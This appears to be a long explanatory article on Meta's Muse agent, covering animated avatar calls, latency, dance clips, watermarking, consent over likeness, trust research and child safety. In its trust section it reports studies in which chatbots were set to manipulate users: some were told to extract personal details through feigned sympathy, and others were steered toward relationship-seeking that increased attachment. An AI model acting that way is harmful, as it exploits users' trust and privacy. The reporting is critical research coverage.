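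The academic paper *MIBURI* (Mughal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, which generates a speaker's gestures directly from the tokens inside Moshi. The paper contrasts this with the usual "bulky pipeline", which converts a language model's output to speech and then encodes that speech again for the gesture model. Skipping those steps saves time, and the tokens carry both the meaning of the words and the sound of the voice. This closely resembles Muse, but Meta hasn't said that it uses this method.

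Meta's researchers had worked on talking faces before. Stony Brook University's *New AI Model Brings Talking Avatars to Life* (2025) describes AV-Flow, a joint project with Meta AI that generates speech, lip movement, expressions and head motion from text. AV-Flow makes photorealistic 3D heads rather than furry cartoon characters, and it has no stated link to Muse.

### Listening and interruptions

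The avatar also moves while the user is speaking. In the announcement reproduced by WebWire, Meta says these reactions let users "tell it's following along". They are weaker evidence of that than Meta implies, and a relevant answer is a much better sign. Someone who nods at every pause looks attentive whether or not they have understood, and software could time a nod from the rise and fall of a voice alone.

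The announcement doesn't explain what drives the avatar when Muse is silent. Muse Realtime Voice might keep producing tokens that stand for silence, which the animation could follow. Moshi, a full-duplex model (one that can listen and speak at the same time), works in roughly this way.

Users can interrupt Muse mid-reply. For this to work well, the software has to distinguish an interruption from a cough, a television or Muse's own voice from the loudspeaker. It also has to stop the sound and picture together and keep track of how much of the reply the user heard. Suppose Muse is listing three recipes, and the user cuts in after the second to ask, "How long does that take?" If the software treats the whole list as already spoken, it may answer about the third recipe, which the user never heard.

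Judging when the user has finished speaking is at least as hard. People often pause mid-sentence, especially when thinking out loud, as Meta recommends. Waiting for a long silence makes the software feel slow, but a shorter wait can cut people off. Better systems also use the speaker's words and intonation. For example, "I'd like to invite Sam and" is clearly unfinished, however long the pause after it.

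9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* reports that Meta's speech-to-text model can determine when someone has finished talking. The article doesn't connect the model with calls, but it shows that Meta had a working detector before the agent launched.

Users of the Meta AI assistant had already been able to interrupt it, change the subject or switch languages in voice conversations since May, according to TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026). The November release brought that kind of conversation to an agent that can act on the user's accounts, and gave the agent an avatar.

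### The three displays and work in the background

During a call, the user can see the avatar full screen, keep it beside the chat or use voice alone. Meta recommends full screen, the closest option to an ordinary video call, for talking "face to face". It suits rehearsals, where part of the difficulty is having someone look at you. Voice alone makes more sense on a walk.

The display beside the chat is probably the most useful for getting things done, because some answers are easier to see than to hear. In Meta's kitchen demonstration, which 智东西 describes, for example, a user and Muse discuss what to eat. Muse suggests restaurants, proposes a recipe that mixes Italian and Mexican cooking, and shows pasta, cheese and other groceries. It then mentions that the user's friend Kristen Kish runs a restaurant nearby and asks whether to invite her over to cook.

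Kish is a chef who won the American television contest *Top Chef* and later became its host, so this is a celebrity appearance in an advertisement. To make such a suggestion about a friend to an ordinary user, Muse would have to know who their friends are, what they do and where they live. It could get some of that from Facebook, Instagram and connected contacts, but a user who had connected very little would get a more generic conversation about pasta.

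The film shows Muse offering to do tasks. In Meta's mock job interview, the user asks it to handle the email to the recruiter after the practice, but Muse can also work during the conversation.

Meta's announcement doesn't describe how the voice model hands such a task to the rest of the agent. Presumably it passes a request to the user's virtual machine and keeps talking, since finding a hotel can take minutes, too long for the avatar to wait in silence. The Muse Wonder language models also matter here, because Meta designed them partly to be better at sustained tasks and at remembering earlier conversations.

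Approval is a harder problem on a call than in a chat. Muse asks for permission before sensitive steps such as purchases. The announcement promotes calls for people whose hands are full, but it doesn't say whether they can approve a purchase by saying "yes" or have to tap the screen. A spoken yes would be convenient, but it could come from someone else in the room, or the user could be saying it to that person. A tap would be safer, but the call would no longer be fully hands-free.

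### Whether Muse can see the user

Based on the evidence so far, a live call with the avatar is probably not a video chat in the normal sense, where both sides send a picture. IT之家 used the phrase "video chat" in its headline, and 智东西 compared the feature to a "video call", which it put in quotation marks. However, Meta's announcement describes only a picture of Muse. All three displays concern what the user sees, and the text never mentions the user's camera.

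Meta's short announcement doesn't mention camera access during calls, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agent lacks it. Meta has promoted camera access before. In May, it advertised real-time visual recognition through the device's camera for Meta AI, as TestingCatalog reported. If callers could show the agent the contents of their fridge, Meta would have had good reason to include that in the kitchen film. Meta AI ran on a model called Muse Spark, so an article from the spring about "Muse" looking through a phone's camera is about a different product from the agent.

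Meta does plan to let the agent see in other ways. At Connect, it said that Muse would be able to act on things in view of Meta's AI glasses, such as a product, a leaflet or a list. A few days later, *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reported that the company was working on persistent screen viewing, which presumably means letting Muse watch the user's screen. The report also predicted calls in the browser. Those arrived in November, but the announcement didn't mention screen viewing.

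Users can tell whether their camera is on during a call by checking the device's indicators. An iPhone shows an orange dot when an app is using the microphone and a green one when an app is using the camera, and most Mac laptops have a green light beside the lens that comes on with the camera. If only the orange dot appears during a call, Muse is receiving the user's voice but no live video.

### The size of the picture and the length of the delay

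According to Meta's figures, reported by IT之家, the system streams vertical video of 448 by 768 pixels at 25 frames a second, and the first sound and picture arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking.

| Meta's figure | What it works out to |
|---|---|
| 25 frames a second | One frame every 40 milliseconds, or 90,000 frames in an hour |
| 448 by 768 pixels | 344,064 pixels in each frame |
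| Both together | About 8.6 million pixels a second |
| A delay of about 870 milliseconds | The length of about 22 frames |

The frame rate is close to cinema film's 24 frames a second, but the picture is fairly small. A video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, a common size for phones, has six times as many pixels as Muse's, so the phone has to enlarge the image to fill the screen. Enlarging harms a fuzzy cartoon less than it would a human face with pores and eyelashes. Few people would notice the low resolution in the smaller display beside the chat.

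Uncompressed video at 8.6 million pixels a second would need about 206 megabits a second, more than many mobile connections can carry. Meta must therefore compress the video before sending it, which takes a little of the 870 milliseconds. In the remaining time, the system has to detect that the user has finished speaking, generate the first tokens, turn them into sound and pictures, and send the result over the network.

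Muse takes 870 milliseconds to reply, which is slow by human standards. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield, Brown and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in filmed conversations in ten languages. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were the quickest, averaging almost no gap, and Danish speakers were the slowest, averaging a little under half a second. Muse's delay is more than four times the overall average and nearly twice the Danish average.

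A person needs around 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word, so a listener who answers after 200 must have begun planning while the other person was still talking. Software can do the same by drafting a reply before the user finishes and discarding it if the sentence ends unexpectedly. This takes extra computing, and Meta didn't say in its announcement whether Muse does it.

A pause of nearly a second can also carry meaning. When one person invites another to something, a delay before the answer often signals a refusal. Callers are unlikely to hear reluctance when a cartoon yeti pauses before agreeing to look up train times, but they might well find the conversation a bit stilted. People do put up with delays on ordinary video calls, though.

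Companies that sell avatar technology publish shorter delays than Meta does. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog about software engineering, gives about 600 milliseconds for Tavus's Phoenix-4 and a median of 180 milliseconds for Anam's CARA-3. Anam's picture is 720 by 480 pixels, almost exactly as many as Muse's, at 25 frames a second. Meta's figure covers the whole wait after the user stops speaking, while the blog describes the Tavus figure as the delay for generating the face. Anam may also have started and stopped the clock at different points, so its shorter delay doesn't establish that its system is nearly five times as fast as Muse's.

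Meta's figure of 870 milliseconds measures the wait for the first sound, which could be "Well" or "Let me see", so a useful answer may take longer. Neither IT之家 nor 智东西 says whether the figure is an average, what sort of connection Meta used or how slow the worst replies were. An occasional three-second silence could annoy a caller far more than a steady 870 milliseconds. There is also no separate figure for voice-only calls, which should be a little faster because they need no picture.

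The same two reports don't give the size of the models, the hardware or the training data. They also don't mention any test in which people rated the avatar or compared it with a competitor's. The only measurements of the system in either report are the delay, the picture size and the frame rate, and all three come from Meta.

### Why live video is hard to generate

Live software has to draw each frame of a talking character before the sentence is complete, whereas a film studio has the whole recording before it starts animating. The software also can't correct a frame that the user has already seen. Engineers call this causal generation, because each frame can depend only on what came before it.

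Faces make this difficult because their movements start before the sounds they go with. When people say "spoon", their lips begin to round for the vowel while they are still saying the "s". Hand gestures, too, often begin before the word they accompany. A model that has received only the "s" can't tell whether "spoon" or "spin" is coming, and waiting for another 200 milliseconds of speech would delay the picture by five frames.

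*LiveGesture* (Saleem et al., 2026) says that most gesture systems assume access to the complete utterance or a long stretch of context. That makes them too slow for real conversation. tianpan.co describes generating all the speech before animating the face as a common mistake. This works for recorded video, but a live avatar has to start moving its mouth before the software has generated the whole sentence.

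Muse composes its own sentences, so its software could generate speech slightly ahead of what the user hears and use the upcoming sounds to animate the avatar. This is an advantage over a person speaking through an avatar. The software would have to discard any speech the user hadn't heard whenever the user interrupted.

Speed also limits the choice of method. At 25 frames a second, the software has an average of 40 milliseconds to produce each frame. If it averages longer than that, the picture stutters or falls behind the voice. Among the research models that tianpan.co lists, JoyStreamer-Flash reaches 16 frames a second on a single graphics processor. MuseTalk, a Tencent project unrelated to Meta's Muse, exceeds 30. MuseTalk saves work by repainting part of an existing picture, which suits lip-sync, but an avatar that gestures also needs new movement in the rest of the frame.

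Errors can also build up during long calls, because these models usually build each new frame from earlier ones. A small mistake in one frame can carry into the next, which may add to it. Suppose a model made every frame just 0.01% brighter than the last. Nobody would notice after a second, but the picture would be 16% brighter after a minute. After ten minutes it would be about four and a half times as bright and would look white. Real errors are less regular, but colours can shift, faces can blur and a character can slowly stop looking like itself.

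In *TalkingMachines*, Low and Wang (2025), researchers at the chatbot company Character.AI, started with an existing model that turns a still image into a short video and adapted it into an 18-billion-parameter model that animates a character from audio. They then trained a second model, the student, to imitate it. The larger context of a whole clip, including later frames, was available to the original model, while the student had access only to past frames. They reported that the student could stream video indefinitely without errors building up.

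Companies that sell live avatars face the same difficulties. In *Voice agents with Realtime Video* (Primas, 2026), the founder of the avatar company LemonSlice covers causal generation, stability over long sessions and the software that keeps everything synchronised. He also argues that a photorealistic face is only the start of making an avatar feel human.

Muse makes calls, so Meta must have dealt with these problems, but it may have used quite different methods. Its choice of characters probably helps. Jolly is a yeti, so viewers have less to compare its lip movements with than they would for a human face. This helps less when users replace Jolly with a human character.

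### What early users found

The Verge tried calls in the iOS app and found that Muse generally replied quickly, though with some pauses, and that the avatar seemed slightly uncanny. That word usually describes a figure that looks almost human, but a cartoon can presumably have the same effect if its expression is slightly late or wrong for the moment.

The other early reports come from users on X, whose posts 智东西 collected within a day of the release. One wrote that Muse did not seem to mistake random background noise for the user repeating its last words. A phone's microphone picks up sound from the phone's own loudspeaker, and an assistant that mistakes noise or echo for a reply will keep interrupting itself. The same user said the avatar stayed in sync with the voice. The user who interrupted Donna, the red-haired cartoon woman, also found the conversation natural.

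The most informative complaint came from someone who had used voice every day since getting it, sometimes for more than an hour at a time. They said Muse often repeated itself after an interruption and sometimes cut in before they had finished a sentence. They posted within hours of Meta's announcement, so they must have been among the users who got the feature early. Meta may have fixed some of the faults since.

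Both faults may come from the difficulties of live conversation, though this is a guess. Muse might cut in because its software takes a pause for thought as the end of the user's turn. It might repeat itself because, after an interruption, it loses track of how much the user has heard and goes back too far.

The complaint is consistent with the praise. Donna's user posted one short exchange with one interruption, while the other user had talked for hours and had many more chances to see something go wrong. The second user's experience is the better guide for anyone planning regular calls. That user didn't complain about the picture getting worse during a long call, but may have been using voice alone.

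This evidence comes from one journalist's trial and a handful of posts, for an app with more than 10 million accounts. People who post on the first day tend to be enthusiasts, and the user who praised the noise handling was replying to Zuckerberg's announcement. An outsider could easily check only the delay, by filming a few dozen calls with a second phone and counting the frames between the end of each question and the start of the reply.

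## Dancing avatars and sharing to Instagram Stories

On 5 November, the day Meta released live calls, Alexandr Wang announced Muse's dancing videos for Instagram Stories in a post on X, according to *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* (Tom's Guide). Meta's written announcement that day, as it appears on WebWire, doesn't mention dancing.

On a call, the avatar responds to the person speaking to it, whereas a dance clip is a finished video that looks the same to everyone. The clip can also reach people who have never installed Muse, including those in countries where the app isn't available.

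### Making the clip

Wang's post showed users how to make the video from their personal Muse avatar. A user who has kept Jolly should therefore get a video of Jolly dancing, and Wang could make one of his dog, Euler.

The request is probably simple, because Muse already has the character and mainly needs instructions for how it should move. The user might choose a dance from a menu or ask for one in the chat, but Meta's announcement doesn't give the steps. Vibes, Meta's older app for making and watching short AI-generated videos, can similarly animate a still picture. According to Meta's help page, users upload a photo, type an instruction that begins with "Animate" and tap Send. The finished video may take some time to appear.

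But it's hard to specify a dance in words. "Animate this yeti doing a shuffle" leaves the software to invent nearly every step. Many dance generators instead use motion transfer, which copies the movement from a recording. The software finds the dancer's shoulders, elbows, hips and knees in each frame and discards the rest of the picture. It then draws a new character in the same sequence of poses. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba used this approach in Animate Anyone, a 2023 system they tested partly on TikTok dance videos.

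Motion transfer would suit Muse if Meta wanted avatars to perform recognisable routines, as the phrase "TikTok dances" in the Tom's Guide headline suggests. It would be harder to apply to Jolly, whose bean-shaped body doesn't have a human dancer's proportions, so a move such as touching the toes would need some adjustment.

### Which model makes the dance

Muse Realtime Avatar, which animates the character on calls, is one candidate. It can already draw the user's avatar in motion, and its vertical picture of 448 by 768 pixels is nearly the right shape for a Story. Enlarging it two and a half times and trimming 20 pixels from both the left and right gives 1080 by 1920 pixels, the usual size for Stories.

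But Meta's announcement links Muse Realtime Avatar only to conversation, where the picture follows Muse's speech. A character dancing to music may not be speaking, so the picture would need to follow something other than speech.

A dance clip also doesn't need a live system, so the software can take a minute to make the video and plan a jump before it starts. The only advantage of using the live model would be that Meta had already built it, and Meta would have to accept the model's limits.

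Muse Video is the obvious alternative. Meta previewed this video generator in July, four months before the dances, and promised it "soon" to creators and in Meta AI. *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) lists two weaknesses that Meta was working on: matching sound to picture, and physically accurate fast motion. Both matter for dancing, although viewers will forgive an impossibly high jump and may notice if an avatar keeps landing after the beat.

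At the time, Muse Video ranked third for text-to-video on Arena, a site where people compare the output of rival models. That ranking reflects general preference, so it's a poor guide to how well the model can make a particular cartoon character dance. Meta could also have used whatever animates pictures in Vibes, or a model it built for Muse and never named.

The dancing clips probably come from a separate video model, mainly because a recorded clip doesn't need the speed that limits the live avatar. It is much less certain that this model is Muse Video. A saved clip's file properties could offer a clue. A resolution of 448 by 768 pixels at 25 frames a second would point to Muse Realtime Avatar. A higher resolution would be less informative, since Meta could have enlarged the video before the user saved it.

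### How the clip reaches Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp

Tom's Guide mentions only Instagram Stories in its headline. IT之家 also names Facebook and WhatsApp in a sentence about Meta's demonstration. The Chinese text is missing the verb before the three names, which is most naturally read as "share to".

Both reports support the claim that a user can make a clip in Muse and show it to people on Meta's other apps. They are weaker evidence for a button in Muse that opens Instagram with the clip ready to post. Such a button would be easy to build, and Vibes offers a precedent. TechRadar's *I’ve been using the new Meta AI Vibes app* found that users could share their videos to Instagram, Facebook Stories and Reels (Instagram's feed of short videos). The destinations listed for Muse's dances are all Meta apps, which also hints at built-in sharing, because users could post a saved video file on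 TikTok just as easily. But Meta would naturally name its own apps in a demonstration even if people had to save the file and upload it themselves.

Posting a clip of the dancing avatar to a Story shows friends what the agent looks like. Neither report suggests that friends can ask the avatar questions or give it tasks from the Story, or that posting the clip gives them access to the agent or its connected accounts.

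Muse has other links with Instagram besides the dances. On 24 November, Karissa Bell reported in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (2026) that Instagram would prompt people to use the agent to sort through their saved posts, which doesn't require an avatar. Two days earlier, Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram chief shares Muse tips for social media managers*, covered an interview in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, recommended Muse for coming up with ideas and finding trends. A user could ask Muse which dances are popular, make a clip of the avatar doing one and post it themselves.

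### Watermarks and AI labels

Even when a dancing character is obviously not real, such as a yeti, viewers might want to know whether a person animated the clip by hand. With a more realistic character, they might want to know whether it is a real dancer with a filter. An invisible watermark or a visible label could help, but Meta promised neither for calls or dances in its November announcement.

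Meta's invisible watermark is called Content Seal. Watermarks of this kind typically make tiny changes to a picture's colours, too small for people to see but regular enough for a detector to find. Meta said in July that pictures made by Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai carried the watermark, and that it survived cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. The company also previewed a tool for checking pictures. It planned to extend Content Seal to video "soon", but it is unclear whether the dance videos had it by November.

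In December 2024, Meta researchers released Video Seal, an open-source system for watermarking video that they designed to withstand compression and cropping. But its release doesn't mean that Meta uses it in Muse.

If the dances carry Content Seal, it would probably survive a screen recording, which captures the same pixels as a series of screenshots and then compresses them. It would be less likely to survive someone filming the phone with another phone, because the second camera adds glare, tilts the picture and changes the colours. Meta's July claim was about screenshots of still images, so it doesn't establish whether the seal would survive either method of copying a video.

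The users who showed off their avatars Rem and Donna on X posted screen recordings of calls, which never went through a sharing button. Any label that Muse adds only when a user exports a dance would miss those videos. A watermark in the live picture might still appear in them.

Since 2024, Meta has added a visible "AI info" label to posts on Instagram and Facebook when it detects certain standard signals in a file or when the person posting says they used AI. Some of those signals are in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a video, and a screen recording doesn't copy them.

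| Signal | Who can detect it | After a screen recording |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible watermark | Someone with the right detector | Probably still there, if the clip had one |
| Metadata in the file | Software that reads the file | Lost |
| Instagram's AI label | Anyone viewing the post | Missing from a new post, unless Instagram detects another signal or the user declares it |

Meta's rules on disclosing AI content also fit Jolly poorly. When Meta introduced them, they required people to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. A fuzzy cartoon is neither, so a user might post one without disclosing it and not break the rules. It is less clear whether the rules cover an avatar that looks human.

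Videos are harder to label on WhatsApp than on the other two apps. Because WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, Meta's servers can't inspect and label a video in a private chat. The app on the phone would have to label it, or the clip would need a visible mark before the user sent it.

A perfect watermark could show that a Meta tool made the clip, but not necessarily that Muse did or that the character is anybody's agent. A missing watermark would show even less, because people were making pictures of Jolly with image generators in September and can presumably make it dance with other companies' software.

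### The Instagram option that Meta withdrew in July

From the launch of Muse Image on Tuesday 7 July 2026, people could tag a public Instagram account in a request to Meta AI. Tagging a friend's account could put that friend's likeness into a new picture, according to Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt*. Instagram's existing controls on photo reuse applied.

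Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the option let users tag any adult's public account, not just a friend's, and that Meta didn't notify the people tagged. Privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities objected, and Fortune described outrage among Instagram users. Meta removed the option on Friday 10 July, three days after the launch. An update to Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) conceded that it had "missed the mark".

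The argument was mostly about who should have to act first. Meta had offered an opt-out and, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse Image in Meta AI for chats & apps*, presented it as a way of giving users control. In Meta's defense, people with public accounts have chosen to let strangers see their photos, and anyone could already take a screenshot and edit it elsewhere.

But a screenshot shows something the person chose to post, while a generated picture can put them in a scene that never happened. An opt-out also does little for someone who posted holiday photos years ago and had no reason to check for a new setting that week. The critics had the better argument, and asking for consent in advance was practical. OpenAI's Sora app, which Engadget describes as now defunct, let people make videos of their friends only after the friends had recorded themselves and decided who could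 use their likeness.

Social Media Today questioned whether the new tools were worth having, noting that Wang had said on a podcast the month before that AI had not made people's experiences "overwhelmingly better". It's hard to ask strangers to give up control of their faces for a novelty that even the executive in charge might not call a great improvement.

In its update, Instagram defended the intention of providing a creative tool and giving people control, then announced that the option was no longer available. It did not say that Meta should have asked for permission. Meta kept the more than 30 Muse Image effects it had added to Stories, which work on photos that users choose themselves. One of them makes a photo look as if it came from a disposable camera.

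### When the dancer is a cartoon, and when it looks like someone

Most of the objections raised in July don't apply to a dance video of Jolly, the yeti avatar. Jolly has no privacy to lose and no reputation outside Meta's control, and the clip starts with the user's own avatar instead of a stranger's account. The stakes are also about as low as for anything Muse does, since a failure only leaves the user with a bad video.

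Choreographers are the people most likely to have a complaint about a dancing avatar. US copyright can protect a choreographed work, but not a simple social dance or a single step. The choreographer Kyle Hanagami sued Epic Games, claiming that a dance performed by characters in the video game *Fortnite* copied part of his routine. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2023, even though the dancers were animated. Whether Muse's dances raise the same issue depends on where Meta got the movements. The company could have hired dancers to record them, and a few generic steps would be hard for anyone to claim.

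An avatar that resembles a real person brings back much of the July problem and makes it worse in one respect. When a user tagged an Instagram account, Meta knew whose likeness they wanted, and its software could check that person's settings. If a user instead describes a colleague's hair, glasses and favourite jumper, the software has no account to check and can't apply the colleague's opt-out.

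A realistic video of the colleague dancing at a funeral could convince people that it happened. A cartoon version would fool almost nobody, but it could still humiliate the colleague, particularly if everyone in the office knew whom it depicted. An AI label would help prevent the deception but not the humiliation.

The colleague could report the video to Instagram, but most of the Story's audience may have seen it by then.

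## How a friendly face affects trust, attachment and privacy

An agent that runs errands needs access to things people normally guard, such as an inbox or a payment card. In the Fortune article that compared Jolly with Clippy, Sataua argued that Meta and OpenAI are betting that friendly mascots will make people more willing to grant that access. But liking a cartoon yeti carries no risk, and plenty of people could enjoy one without giving it access to their bank account.

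### From liking a mascot to trusting an agent

Justin Joseph, the public relations scholar whom Sataua interviewed, thinks a character can shape people's expectations before they have had much chance to judge the agent's work. Someone who finds the character cute may infer that the agent is also "approachable, safe, trustworthy, easy to use". He added that users may treat the agent "less like software and more like a companion or assistant".

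Psychologists call this kind of spillover the halo effect. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version rated his looks, mannerisms and accent as more appealing, although he was the same man in both. Joseph's inference from "cute" to "safe" has the same form. But rating an accent carries no risk, and people may think harder before connecting their email.

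Ed Zitron's opinion that AI mascots are purely marketing is compatible with Joseph's, because Zitron was explaining why companies make mascots and Joseph was describing their effect on users. A character that Meta made for publicity could still lower people's guard.

Sataua also cited a Vogue Business survey in which 72% of respondents said they would not share card details. Only 31% would let an AI agent do their shopping, even if it understood their taste and knew their purchase history. These figures suggest why companies want more trust, but they don't show that a mascot would produce it.

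People's stated views on privacy are also a poor guide to their behavior. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, found that many MIT students would give up their friends' email addresses for a free pizza, including students who said they cared about privacy. Some of the reluctant 72% might therefore share their card details with an agent that saved them an afternoon of shopping, whatever it looked like. Muse's first users joined before Jolly existed, so the default mascot can't have been the reason they signed up.

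Meta has a financial interest in this trust even without advertising. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) quoted Mark Zuckerberg as expecting to profit over time "by taking a small fee from transactions". A user who lets Muse shop for them would then be worth more to Meta than one who only chats with it.

### A four-week trial of text and voice

The best-known experiment on talking to a chatbot measured attachment rather than willingness to share data. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, to talk to a voice with a neutral manner, or to talk to a more expressive and engaging one. They also varied the topic, letting some participants discuss anything and giving others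 a daily prompt about either a personal or a non-personal subject.

The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. At first, voice looked better than text because its users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot. This advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily, especially those with the neutral voice. The differences between the groups were small, generally a fraction of a point on four- or five-point scales.

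People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less, whichever version they had. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than four weeks without it.

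Among heavy users, conversations about non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence than open-ended conversations were. This is the most relevant result for Muse because it suggests that a person could come to depend on an agent by asking it for practical help all day, without ever confiding in it.

The trial is good evidence that an expressive voice doesn't automatically make people lonely or dependent. It is weaker evidence about Muse's calls, because ChatGPT had no face and could not act on participants' accounts. Most participants also used it for only a few minutes a day, while the Muse user who complained on X about interruptions had sometimes talked for more than an hour at a time.

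A chatbot's manner may matter more than its voice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson, Saunders and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and tested the effects on 3,532 people across several trials. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the novelty wore off, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more interest in future AI companionship. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

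Moderate relationship-seeking produced the most attachment, and stronger versions seem to have put people off. This finding applies to Muse better than most, because any chatbot could behave this way. It suggests that the controls for Muse's manner and unprompted suggestions deserve at least as much attention as the choice of avatars.

### Faces, cuteness and trust

The research on faces and human-like design supports parts of Joseph's argument, though the effects vary with the design and the audience.

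In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a self-driving one, and others rode in the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a human voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless version and blamed it less for a crash. Like Muse, the car acted on the user's behalf, which makes the experiment more relevant than many newer ones about chat. But because the drive was simulated, nobody's life or data was at risk.

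A voice can also make information seem more reliable. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 Americans answers that appeared to come from a language model. People who both heard and read the answers rated the system as more human-like and the information as more accurate than people who only read them. A Muse user who hears a confident hotel recommendation might check it less carefully than one who only reads it.

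Cuteness seems to help most after something has gone wrong. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (Lv, Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) found that customers were more tolerant of a cute assistant's mistakes, felt more tenderness towards it and expected less of it. The effect weakened when the failure was serious or the customer was short of time. Users might therefore forgive Jolly for suggesting a closed restaurant, but probably not for deleting their inbox.

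Those lower expectations are a problem for the trust argument. People may forgive an agent they see as sweet but slightly hopeless, yet not trust it with their bank account. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that, among 410 people, those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for feelings took, if anything, less. The evidence is correlational, but it may apply here, because a furry creature with rosy cheeks presumably suggests feelings more than intelligence.

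In the broadest recent test, 3,500 people in ten countries held live, open-ended conversations with an AI system (Schimmelpfennig, Díaz, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally*). A more human-like design made people see the system as more human but did not consistently increase engagement or trust. Some design choices that raised reported trust in Brazil lowered it in Japan, where Meta has since launched Muse, among other places, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* The experiments varied how the system conversed, so they don't show how people in Brazil or Japan would react to Jolly's face.

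People may also disclose more to a machine because it isn't human. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency (2014) had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer. Participants who believed that software controlled the interviewer were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a person did, although both groups saw the same kind of character. If that holds for Muse, people could disclose more to an obviously artificial yeti than to a realistic human face.

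A chatbot can draw out personal information without a face. *Malicious LLM-based conversational AI makes users reveal personal information* (Zhan, Carrillo, Seymour and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to extract personal details got significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective approach was social, with the chatbot offering sympathy or seeming to share things in return, and users did not see it as especially risky. The study shows that friendliness can change what people disclose, but it gives no reason to think that Meta instructs Muse to extract personal details.

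In all the disclosure experiments, participants revealed facts one at a time in chat. Someone who connects an email account to Muse gives it years of correspondence in a few taps, so we can't infer from these experiments how a mascot affects the decision to connect one.

No published experiment appears to have tested Muse's avatars. A good one would randomly give new users Jolly, a human-looking avatar or a plain icon, then count the accounts they connect, the permissions they grant and the requests they approve. After a month, researchers could check how many users had disconnected anything. Meta could easily run this test with its own users, and may have done so without publishing the result.

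### Children and the age limit

Children and teenagers have less experience than adults of judging salespeople and software. Child-safety campaigners and AI experts warned TechRadar in November that Muse and the Muse Charm device create severe risks for these age groups. They were concerned about the combination of a cuddly, toy-like design with always-on microphones and ambient recording.

Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant for adults, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the minimum age as 18. This addresses the complaint that Meta offers Muse to children, but not the complaint that children will want to use it. A five-year-old who cannot read can still pick up a parent's phone, tap the call button and talk to Jolly. Checking the account holder's age would not help because the account would belong to an adult. The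 agent might also have access to the parent's email.

The complaint about recording is stronger for devices than for the app, where a call starts only when someone taps the phone icon. Meta sells Muse Charm through Muse and in its Meta Lab stores, so an adult could buy one and let a child play with it. How serious that is depends partly on whether the device records between conversations, which is unclear.

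Before Muse existed, the campaign group Fairplay raised similar concerns about AI toys in a warning endorsed by more than 150 experts and organisations (Michigan Public, 2025). It argued that toys designed to behave like friends exploit children's trust, disrupt their relationships with people and collect their data. Jolly looks and talks like such a toy, though Muse isn't marketed as one and has much more access to the household than a talking toy does.

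Meta's record with chatbots adds to the distrust. In a 2025 statement, Mark Meador, a commissioner at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, cited news reports that Meta's internal guidance had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Reuters at the time that the examples were wrong and that it had removed them. Fairplay's *Campaign* against those earlier chatbots asked Meta to stop offering them to anyone under 18, and more than 80 other organisations joined its letter. Meta has formally set that age limit for Muse, though younger people may still be able to use it.

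It is less clear how Meta enforces the limit. Muse can draw on a user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, which normally include a date of birth, but children can lie about their age. Meta is also expanding its use of AI to identify young users under an $18 billion settlement over the harms of social media. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported that digital rights groups object because the data collected for such checks could be leaked, hacked or misused. The article doesn't connect the system with Muse. Using it there could identify some teenagers who have their own accounts, but Meta would also have to analyse more data about everyone else.

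### Whether California's companion-chatbot law covers Muse

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots". As enacted, it defines these as AI systems that converse in natural language, give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also mentions anthropomorphic features and the ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Muse can have a name, a face and a voice, and it remembers its user's preferences.

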